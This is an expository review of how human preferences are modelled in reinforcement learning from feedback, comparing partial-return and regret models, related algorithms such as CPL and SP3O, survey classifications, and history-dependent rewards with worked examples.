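### What people preferred in a delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking subjects to judge clips of a van on a 10 × 10 grid. They recruited the subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the task. Every other step gave −1 on ordinary road or −2 on brick. A coin added 1 to the reward and a roadblock subtracted 1.

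Subjects first learned these rules by driving the van themselves, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

Because the true reward was known, the researchers could compute each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the answers better. They fitted only the scale of the reward and used ten-fold cross-validation to test the predictions on answers left out of the fitting.

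| Model | Average cross-entropy on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model's loss was about 0.12 lower than that of guessing, and the partial return model's was about 0.07 lower. Neither model predicted individual answers well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving each actual answer a probability of roughly 57%, and partial return's loss of 0.62 corresponds to roughly 54%. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 under either model.

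A second, more direct test used pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Partial return can't explain this, because the difference in partial return was the same for all the pairs being compared.

The researchers then hid the true reward and tried to learn it from the answers. This is harder with regret, because V\* changes whenever the estimated reward changes, and recomputing it at every training step takes a lot of computation. They therefore prepared a set of policies and calculated in advance how much of each reward feature each policy would collect in total from each state. For any weights on the features, the value of each policy is then a weighted sum of these totals, and the highest value approximates V\*. The method assumes that the reward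 is linear in known features, and the approximation can be poor if no policy in the set suits the new weights.

With training sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average returns were almost always higher. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. In 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, each model learned from simulated answers that fitted its own assumptions, and the regret model still did better at every training set size.

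The human results come from a single task without discounting or chance, so they can't separate regret from change in expected return. The training may also have favoured regret. Subjects learned that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome, which encouraged them to think about where the van was heading, and they knew the rules better than most raters would. But optimal routes were hard to work out, which should have hurt the regret model.

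The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return model learn. Without it, that model's policies did worse than random ones. The choice of clips therefore favoured partial return, which makes the comparison of learned policies a conservative test of regret's advantage. The exact losses in the table also depend on the mixture of pairs the researchers chose. The study is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret specifically.

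### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems built on the return model work so well even if people judge by regret. Both models add up a number g(s, a) over the steps of each clip and put the difference between the two totals through the logistic function. The standard training procedure fits g to people's answers. The resulting g is the reward if people judge by partial return, but it is the optimal advantage A\* if they judge by regret. In the second case, engineers then use A\* as though it were the reward.

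With an exact A\*, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest total available from any state is 0. An agent gets this total only by choosing an action with an advantage of 0 at every step, and these are the optimal actions under the true reward. This holds for any discount factor, because the best future total is still 0 after discounting.

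A\* is also the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, averaged over possible next states. Each step's reward already reflects its long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. But if engineers knew they had an advantage function, they could skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest g in each state.

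Errors in the fitted advantage can make the mistake harmful. Comparing equally long clips doesn't determine a constant added to every step, so the fit can move the best action's value away from 0. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal and back has a total advantage of −2. If the fit adds 1.1 to every step, this loop totals 0.2, and an agent maximising total reward repeats it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent instead tries to end the episode, which is harmful when the best policy is to keep going. Choosing the action with the highest g in each state avoids both problems, because adding the same constant to every action doesn't change which one is highest.

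Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated answers based on regret. In only 75 runs did using the fitted advantage as a reward perform differently from simply choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage. The sign of the best loop correctly predicted which approach did better in 73 of those runs. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, when there is nothing more to gain or lose, brought the best action's value closer to 0 but did not completely remove the problem. The researchers warn against concluding that the return model is safe to use.

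The mistake can also matter if the environment changes, because A\* depends on how the old environment worked. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps by the left path or four by the right, and each step gives a reward of −1. The fitted advantage is −2 for turning right and 0 for every other step towards the goal. If the left path ices over and each step there takes three attempts on average, the right path becomes quicker, because it takes four steps and the left takes an average of six. The left path still has the higher total under the fitted function, since every attempt there still earns 0.

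The same paper reinterprets the training of chat models, which maximises each reply's score as though the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify in a long conversation if the score is a reward, because it ignores all later rewards. But the same training code is justified if the score is an optimal advantage, since choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is then the right policy for the whole conversation. Under that interpretation, a reward model built from single replies could teach a chat model to ask a question that helps three turns later, but only if raters recognised the question's value when they compared the replies.

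### Learning the policy directly

Contrastive Preference Learning, or CPL, makes deliberate use of the link between regret and good actions. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, with weight α. For this agent, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

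Putting this into the regret model gives each clip the score

Σₜ γᵗ α log π\*(aₜ|sₜ)

CPL replaces π\* with the policy being trained and minimises the usual cross-entropy. It needs neither a reward function nor reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and no discount, a clip's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula is the probability that the policy would choose all the actions in the clip. If the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in another 0.5 and 0.1, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

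Hejna and colleagues note that the approach can include a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) includes such a version. With this penalty, the score is a sum of log-ratios, as in Direct Preference Optimization. That formula needs a shared start state and a correction for luck under the return model, but not under the regret model, where clips can start anywhere and luck isn't part of the score.

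The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which also settles the unknown constant, because adding a constant to every log-probability would change that sum. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy, given unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model with Bradley-Terry noise. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions no clip shows.

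The bonus for varied behaviour lowers a clip's score when the clip passes through states with several equally good actions. If four actions are equally good, the best policy gives each a probability of a quarter, so each has an advantage of α log(1/4) instead of 0. With α = 0.1, a 25-step clip through such states scores about 3.5 lower than one through states with only one good action. CPL's model then predicts that 97% of people prefer the second clip, although neither contains a mistake.

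On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL learned from camera images and performed as well as reinforcement learning methods. It was 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks. These results show that the algorithm is practical, but they don't show whether people judge by regret.

### Whose future does the rater imagine?

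V\* describes what a perfect agent could still achieve, which raters may not know. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell optimal clips from suboptimal ones, which is less true of people with little expertise. For example, a rater may think a chess position is bad because they don't see the sacrifice that would save it.

Even a rater who knows the best policy might not want to assume that the agent will follow it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it falls, and the long road is worth 5. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a car that falls 10% of the time should take the long road, because its average on the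 cliff road is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A rater who assumes perfect driving will teach this car to take the cliff road.

Their belief-based model therefore replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the rater imagines the agent following. They tested how these beliefs affect training in a small grid world with cliffs, where the agent acts at random some fraction of the time. Simulated raters answered as though this fraction were 0%, 10%, 30% or 50%, and they used CPL to train the agent on those answers. The table gives the average return.

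| Random actions the rater assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. With 10% random actions, assuming a perfect agent worked better than the correct belief, and with 30% it was only slightly worse. In this example, optimism did serious harm only when the agent was very unreliable, but undue pessimism about a perfect agent cut its return by more than half.

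Dandekar and colleagues used simulated driving to test whether beliefs affect real answers. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

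The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of the two video groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash gave more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general, but people who saw the crash wrote more critical comments about the car's skills.

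Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of videos of the agent's current behaviour between rounds of questions, to inform the raters without manipulating them.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a model between partial return and regret. The rater adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how the policy they are watching would do from there. For a clip of L steps, the score is

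r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r_{L−1} + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂(s_L, a_L)

where Q̂ is the rater's estimate of the return from the last step onwards. The rater only has to extrapolate from behaviour they have seen. Fürnkranz and colleagues had a similar idea in 2012, when they supplied a fixed policy for the rest of each trajectory so that the expert didn't need to know the best one.

This model gives the expected answer for the car and the wall, but it doesn't subtract the value of the start state, so a player who begins a queen ahead gets a higher score. The *SP3O* algorithm still works despite this because it updates the policy using averages over many pairs. A lucky start makes all the actions that might follow look better, so it adds noise but doesn't favour any of them on average.

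The model also implies a best clip length. If raters have time to watch N steps in total and misjudge the future by up to ν, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

Longer clips reduce the second term because the misjudged future is further away, but they increase the first because raters see fewer clips. With γ = 0.99, a misjudgement at the end of a 50-step clip still counts 61% as much as one at the start. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length grew with the number of steps raters could watch, as the formula predicts.

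Assmus and colleagues compared *SP3O* with three methods that learn from whole trajectories without a reward model. On three simulated robots, at least one of its clip lengths beat all three methods when the task was longest. But a program supplied the answers. It used the actual rewards from the rest of each run as its estimate of the future, and it answered each question 50 times. Human raters would have to guess the future and would rarely see a pair more than once. In a second test, *SP3O* trained a language model to write less toxic text, comparing single sentences instead of whole passages. It beat one rival and roughly matched another, but a toxicity classifier judged each sentence by itself, so this test doesn't measure how people look ahead.

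### Training raters to fit the model

Developers could keep their preference model and try to get people to judge clips the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery task. In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities, then judged clips without seeing it. A third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Each experiment had a control group without the intervention.

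| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train in the same task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Train in the same task | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
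| Train, then switch task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train, then switch task | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training people and then giving them a new task with a different reward is closest to real use, but only the training in partial return carried over to the new task. The subjects trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them out. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

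Even so, in the new task the untrained control group's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This supports the original delivery study, but the new task had only ten people per group and used a similar grid. The significance tests also appear to treat each answer as independent, although each person gave dozens, so the p-values are probably too low.

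Training people in partial return made their answers fit that model but still produced a worse reward in the same task. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. If so, making people fit the model more closely is not enough when the preferences it predicts don't determine the best policy.

A further experiment added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to shift answers towards change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

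Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking for both kinds of judgement, because each gives information the other doesn't. In the gamble, judgements of outcomes show only that winning beats playing safe. If someone judges that the gamble isn't worth taking, we learn that the prize is worth less than 10.

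## How do surveys of the field classify preferences that are not about returns?

Partial return and regret are two of the ways researchers have modelled what people judge when they compare behaviour. Wirth and colleagues collected several others in their 2017 survey, and many of them do not add up rewards.

Their definition of the learning problem doesn't mention reward either. A policy satisfies a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. This is sometimes impossible. If a gamble loses 60% of the time, no policy makes winning more likely than losing, and the best an agent can do is never gamble. Satisfying one preference can also mean violating another. An algorithm therefore needs some way to turn many answers into one policy, and Wirth and colleagues sort the algorithms by what they learn from the answers:

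- a policy, with nothing in between
- a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state
- a utility function, which gives a number to a state, a step or a whole trajectory

Their overview has 15 entries, each covering one algorithm or a few related ones. Two learn a policy, two learn a preference model and 11 learn a utility function. Only one of the three kinds of utility function assumes a sum of step rewards.

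### Learning a policy directly

One example is Wilson and colleagues' method, whose expert prefers the clip closer to what a target policy would have done. If d measures the distance between two trajectories and τ^π is a trajectory produced by the target policy π, the probability of a preference is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | π) = Φ( (E[d(τ₂, τ^π)] − E[d(τ₁, τ^π)]) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. (The survey prints the two distances the other way round, which would make the expert prefer the clip further from the target.) With σ = 1, a clip at an average distance of 2 beats one at a distance of 3 about 76% of the time.

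The algorithm begins with a probability for every candidate policy. It draws two policies and runs both from the same start state. The expert compares the results, and the algorithm updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. At the end it returns the most probable policy.

If the distance adds up step by step, this resembles a return with a penalty at each step, except that the penalty depends on where the target policy would be at that moment. Visiting the right states in the wrong order therefore scores badly, whereas an undiscounted sum of state rewards would give both orders the same score. The weakness is the choice of distance. Wilson and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to use when states have many dimensions, and a task with discrete states may have no natural distance.

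Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) avoided needing a distance by having the expert compare trajectories from two policies many times and ranking the policies by how often each won. Their method needs many answers, because answers about one pair of policies can't be reused for another. It also ranks policies differently from expected return. In the earlier driving example, the policy with a 10% risk of crashing wins 90% of its comparisons with staying parked, whether a crash is worth −50 or −100. An agent that maximises expected return would stay parked if a crash were worth −100.

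### Learning which action is better

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues built the main example of a preference model in 2012. Their algorithm improves a policy in rounds:

1. It picks some states and tries every available action in each of them, following the current policy after that action.
2. The expert compares the resulting trajectories, and each answer counts as a preference between the two first actions.
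3. For every pair of actions, a classifier learns to predict from the state which action the expert prefers.
4. In each state, every classifier votes for one action, and the new policy takes the action with the most votes.

Three actions require three classifiers, and ten require 45. The method never assigns a numerical value to a trajectory, so it doesn't need to assume that such a value exists. But it does need a fixed list of actions and a way to start the agent in any chosen state.

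Some problems with the Markov assumption remain even without a reward. Suppose the security robot's owner wants it to check both the front door (a) and the back door (b), the task has a single state, and the current policy always checks the front door. The expert compares aa with ba and prefers ba, so the algorithm switches to always checking the back door. In the next round the expert compares ab with bb and prefers ab, so the algorithm switches back. It alternates between two bad policies because the policy, like a Markov reward, can't depend on which door the robot has already checked.

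### Three kinds of utility

A value-based utility scores a state by everything likely to follow from it. In 2012 and 2015, Wirth and Fürnkranz learned one from annotated chess games. Annotators mark positions as well as moves, with symbols for a slight, moderate or decisive advantage. The algorithm turned these marks into 2.12 million preferences and fitted a weighted sum of 15 position features to them. The program then chose the move leading to the position with the highest utility. It played nearly as well as a program using a near-optimal hand-written utility function.

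Adding up these utilities over a game would make no sense, since a player who stays a queen ahead for 40 moves has not gained 40 queens. Like regret, the annotations depend on more than what has happened so far. Judgements of the present moment alone, like judgements of single actions, would be harder to use because they don't show whether one visit to a good state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one. Annotators also assume good play from then on, so Wirth and colleagues warn that value-based utilities are hard to transfer to other tasks.

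A return-based utility scores a whole trajectory without dividing the score between its steps. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) used one to teach a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting or running. Given a description of the situation and the settings of the robot's controller, their utility predicts how good the handover will be. The robot can therefore search for better settings without trying each one on a person. Performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many preferences this took or how far the result was from the best possible.

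Akrour and colleagues' share of time in each cluster of states is also a return-based utility. It ranks trajectories as a sum of state rewards would only if they all have the same length. Suppose a person ranks runs by the share of time spent in a good cluster G rather than a bad cluster B. One step in G and two steps in G both have a share of 100%, so they tie, and a discounted sum must satisfy

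r(G) = r(G) + γ r(G)

Someone who judges how well a robot drives on average, however long the drive, may prefer a step in G to a step in B but be indifferent between one step and two steps in the same state. If discounted total reward represents these preferences, then r(G) = r(G) + γr(G), so r(G) = 0 for any γ above 0. The same argument gives r(B) = 0. But then a step in G ties with a step in B, although the person prefers G.

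The third kind, reward-based utility, is the return model, which gives each step its own number and adds them up. Wirth and colleagues put their own 2016 method here, along with Christiano and colleagues' neural network and a few others. They list Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method under both this heading and the previous one, which is reasonable because its demonstrations all had the same length. Only about half of the 11 utility entries rely on a sum over steps.

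Wirth and colleagues recommend reward-based utility where no small, well-defined set of policies is available. Standard reinforcement learning can use it directly, whereas policy search methods usually handle fewer than about a hundred policy parameters. Reward-based utility also doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it is often simpler to learn and easier to reuse. But they require the expert's own criterion to be Markov. An expert who knows more than the agent's state records can easily violate this, for example by watching the whole room while the robot sees only what is in front of its camera.

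### Is a surrogate reward enough?

Wirth and colleagues give two reasons for writing "utility" instead of "reward". An expert's standards can change during training, so the function may have to fit a changing target. The expert may also judge by a true reward that isn't Markov, which no algorithm can reconstruct from step rewards. Wirth and colleagues say this reconstruction is unnecessary, because a function that leads to the same optimal policy is sufficient.

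The surveys don't say when such a function exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it always exists if the best behaviour is a policy that picks one definite action in each state. This condition holds in many cases where a Markov reward can't reproduce the full ranking of trajectories.

There may be no such function when the best behaviour depends on information that isn't in the state. In the security robot's single-state task, if one door has a higher reward than the other, the optimal policy checks that door twice and never covers both. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that always check the same door. The best of these policies picks a door at random each time and covers both in half of its runs. A robot that remembered its first check could cover both every time. Using a surrogate here therefore means failing in at least half of all runs, and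 possibly in all of them.

Even when a suitable surrogate exists, fitting comparisons may not find it. Suppose a kitchen robot chooses a base and then a topping, and its state records only which of the two choices comes next. A customer ranks the six possible dishes as follows:

1. Rice with curry
2. Toast with jam
3. Toast with butter
4. Toast with curry
5. Rice with jam
6. Rice with butter

A reward of 1 for rice and 1 for curry makes the robot serve the best dish, rice with curry, so a surrogate exists. But suppose the customer compares every pair of dishes once and an algorithm fits the Bradley-Terry model to the 15 answers. Dishes with toast win nine comparisons and dishes with rice win six, so toast gets the higher reward. Among the toppings, curry wins seven, jam five and butter three. The robot therefore serves toast with curry, which the customer ranks fourth.

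The fit spreads its errors over all the comparisons, while the surrogate utility only has to be right about the best option. Wirth and colleagues write that it is generally unclear how the loss for the utility relates to the loss for the policy, and that researchers simply assume a policy with higher expected utility will produce more preferred trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this assumption tacit. It adds that algorithms learn rewards by comparing trajectories but use them to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

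Asking more questions about the agent's current behaviour can help. If the customer compares toast with curry against rice with curry four more times and prefers rice each time, the fitted model gives rice a higher reward than toast. The robot then serves the right dish, although the model still misranks some of the others. This is a good reason to keep collecting answers during training. It also makes the surrogate argument more plausible for methods that do so than for methods that fit one fixed set of comparisons.

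### What the 2017 survey left open

Wirth and colleagues end with a list of assumptions that limited the methods of the time.

Surveys of the field first name the total order that a single-valued utility imposes on trajectories. None of the utility-based methods could return a set of policies that each make a different trade-off between goals. Only Busa-Fekete and colleagues handled incomparable trajectories, counting each such pair as a tie. Wirth and colleagues suggest learning a utility with several dimensions instead, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* is a recent step in that direction.

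Another assumption is that every comparison counts equally. Wirth and colleagues would give most weight to comparisons among the best trajectories, since these matter most for the final policy, or to comparisons involving dangerous trajectories if the aim is to prevent accidents. Every method they reviewed used equal weights, but many collected more comparisons of trajectories that were already good, which has a similar effect.

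The methods also assumed a single start state. Wirth and colleagues propose using the advantage function to correct for the expected value of each start state. Knox and colleagues' regret model, published five years later, does this.

Finally, no method could be risk-averse, meaning that none could guarantee a limit on how badly things can go. Wirth and colleagues suggest weighting preferences about risky trajectories much more heavily. This would probably make the learned penalty for a crash more accurate, but it would not guarantee a limit, because an agent that maximises expected return still accepts some chance of a crash if the average return is high enough.

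### How later surveys changed the classification

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), which first appeared at a conference in 2022, builds on the same framework but mentions preference models in only one sentence. It divides utilities into linear and non-linear instead of value-based, return-based and reward-based, so readers can no longer see which methods assume a sum over steps. It keeps the word "utility" but explains it by saying that what counts as optimal depends on the expert's views, and it omits the earlier argument about the Markov property.

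They add a section on theoretical guarantees, which includes a result from Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021). The result assumes only that a trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of d features of the whole trajectory, so the reward need not be Markov or a sum of step rewards. If the transition rule is known, the total loss over N rounds of learning grows roughly as d√N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This shows that guarantees are possible without the return model, as long as someone supplies the right trajectory features.

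Abdelkareem and colleagues repeat most of the 2017 list of limits and proposed remedies. They report finding no work on risk-averse tasks, and they add a warning that malicious users could teach an agent bad behaviour. They also repeat that most methods assume a shared start state. By then this no longer described the leading methods well, because Christiano and colleagues' model ignored differences in start state.

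*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents itself as the natural continuation of the 2017 survey. It describes that survey as mainly covering methods that learn policies without a reward model. This is misleading, since 11 of the earlier survey's 15 entries learn a utility, and about half of those score single steps. The newer survey covers only methods that get information about the goal solely from a reward model. It mentions criteria that involve no utility, but says that most work uses a utility, and it concentrates on that work.

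Within this narrower range, the survey covers many more kinds of feedback, such as corrections, ratings and written comments. It extends the return model from comparisons to these other kinds by following a framework by Jeon and colleagues (2020), which treats each kind as a choice between options and scores each option by the expected return of the trajectories it stands for. For example, pressing an emergency stop counts as choosing the trajectory up to that moment with its last step repeated until the end. If the rewards without a stop are 2, 1, −4 and −4, letting the robot continue scores −5, while stopping it after the second step scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.

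The survey also gives alternatives more space than Abdelkareem and colleagues do. It covers regret, rewards that depend on history, and theory that allows cyclic preferences. It also describes a model by Bobu and colleagues (2020) for choices among many similar options. If a person likes a left route and a right route equally, and a second, nearly identical left route becomes available, the usual formula predicts that they will go left two thirds of the time. Bobu and colleagues' model accounts for this similarity and described people's choices better in their experiments.

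The July 2025 journal version covers control and robotics most fully, where many of the basic techniques began, and has a separate section on language models.

In the same year, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the reward model itself the subject. They sort methods by where the reward comes from and whether it is learned from demonstrations, goals or preferences. Learning a policy directly gets one sentence, and preference models of the kind Fürnkranz and colleagues used do not appear. They start with the Bradley-Terry model of summed rewards, note that it may not match reality, and then present two alternatives. One gives some steps more weight than others, and the other is regret. (Their formula for regret has the wrong sign, so as printed it favours the worse clip.)

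| Survey | What the algorithms learn | Incomparable trajectories | Different start states | Equal weight for every answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues | Policy, preference model or utility | Open; proposes a utility with several dimensions | Open; proposes the advantage | Open | Open; proposes heavier weights |
| Abdelkareem and colleagues | Policy or utility | Open; same proposal | Open; same proposal | Mentioned only as a remedy for risk | Open; same proposal |
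| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Mainly a reward model | Cites work on several objectives | Not in its closing discussion | Not in its closing discussion | Cites first methods |
| Yu and colleagues | Reward model | Proposes rewards with several dimensions | Not discussed | Covers answers that state how strong a preference is | Not discussed |

### A default with few arguments behind it

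Papers on new methods now rarely explain why they use the return model. *PB²* cites the 2017 survey for its setting and fits a Bradley-Terry reward without discussing the other branches. Broader overviews are similar. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly model preference data with Bradley-Terry, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents fitting a Bradley-Terry reward as the usual first step. The omission matters less for single answers from a language model, because each answer gets only one score and there are no rewards to sum.

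*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives three arguments for the standard formula. The formula makes gradients easy to compute. It also satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the other options available don't affect how a person chooses between two. Finally, Jeon and colleagues showed that it assumes as little as possible about a person who, on average, chooses options within some margin of the best. But all three arguments concern how scores turn into choices. None of them supports the assumption that a trajectory's score is a sum over its steps, and they would apply equally to regret or to a score for the whole trajectory.

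These models sum rewards over a trajectory because standard reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, which is a strong practical argument. Christiano and colleagues' network could learn from raw images, while the older alternatives needed a distance between trajectories, a short list of actions or hand-made features. Some direct evidence also suggests that a less structured model can do worse. Abramson and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict people's feedback and used its predictions as the reward, without assuming any underlying utility. It performed worse than a version of the Bradley-Terry model. But these arguments are about ease of training, and don't show that people judge behaviour by adding up its parts.

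In its chapter on collecting answers, the same survey warns that the beginning and end of a video may influence people disproportionately, but its standard model of those answers does not include this effect. It also acknowledges that most work implicitly assumes that any task can be expressed as maximising expected total reward, and that researchers dispute this.

Most current work involves a narrower choice than the one Wirth and colleagues described. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) names partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models. Both score a clip by adding up one number per step, so researchers now disagree mostly about which number to add.

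## What can replace the return when preferences depend on history or risk?

A person can have consistent preferences, and give every trajectory a score, even when no discounted sum of Markov rewards matches those scores. This happens when the value of a step depends on what came before it, or when the person cares about more than the average outcome. Such preferences violate one of the axioms behind the discounted return, usually memorylessness or an axiom about lotteries. In many cases, a discounted return can represent the preferences once the right memory is added to the state.

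### Adding memory to the state

Suppose a robot can reach a corridor past a shelf, where it picks up a key, or past a window. In the corridor it either tries a locked door or waits. Trying the door without the key sets off an alarm. The owner therefore prefers

- shelf, then door, to shelf, then wait
- window, then wait, to window, then door

If the state records only the robot's location, the owner's preferences conflict in the same way as those of the security robot's owner. For any γ, trying the door would have to earn more than waiting after the shelf but less than waiting after the window.

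Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has the key solves the problem. The reward can then be 1 for trying the door with the key, −1 for trying it without the key, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the four returns are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.9, which is the order the owner wants.

The agent needs the memory bit as well. If the shelf is empty half the time, a robot that can't remember whether it found a key has to act the same way whether or not it has one. Before discounting, always trying the door earns 0 on average, while a robot with the memory bit tries the door only when it has the key and earns 0.5.

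Engineers often write this kind of memory as a reward machine, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them. In the definition from *RM-VLM* (2026), a labelling function turns each environment state into a list of facts, such as "at the shelf". These facts determine the next memory state, and each move between memory states has a reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market that pays 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. A machine with five memory states can represent this task. But an ordinary reward machine can't represent payments that vary at random, because each move has a single fixed reward.

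### When nobody knows what to remember

Storing the whole history in the state always works but is rarely practical. A robot that moves between ten rooms for 20 steps can have up to 10²⁰ histories, whereas adding one bit to record whether it has a key only doubles the number of states from ten to 20.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a test for when two histories can share a memory state. They must end in the same physical state, the person must be indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions must still hold after any shared next step. Histories that visit the shelf once or twice before the corridor can therefore share a memory state, but a history that passes the shelf can't share one with a history that passes the window. Haskell proves that merging histories this way gives the smallest memory that still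 allows step-by-step evaluation. Applying the test requires knowing the person's preferences over every history and plan, so it defines a goal for a learning algorithm but doesn't provide the algorithm.

Some algorithms learn from experience which parts of the history to keep in memory. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, consider a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and is still waiting. They combine standard reinforcement learning with methods for learning automata, which are machines with a finite memory, and prove that some combinations eventually find an optimal policy.

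Learning can take many more interactions when the algorithm is not given the memory. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), an algorithm that was given the reward machine learned the four largest benchmark tasks in 3,800 to 5,800 interactions. In one comparison, the corresponding algorithm without the machine took about 160,000.

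These agents observe their rewards, which give more information than comparisons do. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) studies how to learn such machines by asking which of two sequences is better and whether a proposed machine is correct. A rater can compare sequences but would struggle to judge whether a machine is correct. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) instead collects pairs of trajectories that must lead to different memory states and uses a logic solver to find a machine that separates them.

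### Learning a hidden state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a neural network to learn the memory and the reward together. In their model,

G(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here h is a hidden state that the rule δ updates after every step. It can represent something in the world that the state leaves out, such as a key, or something in the person's mind, such as a mood.

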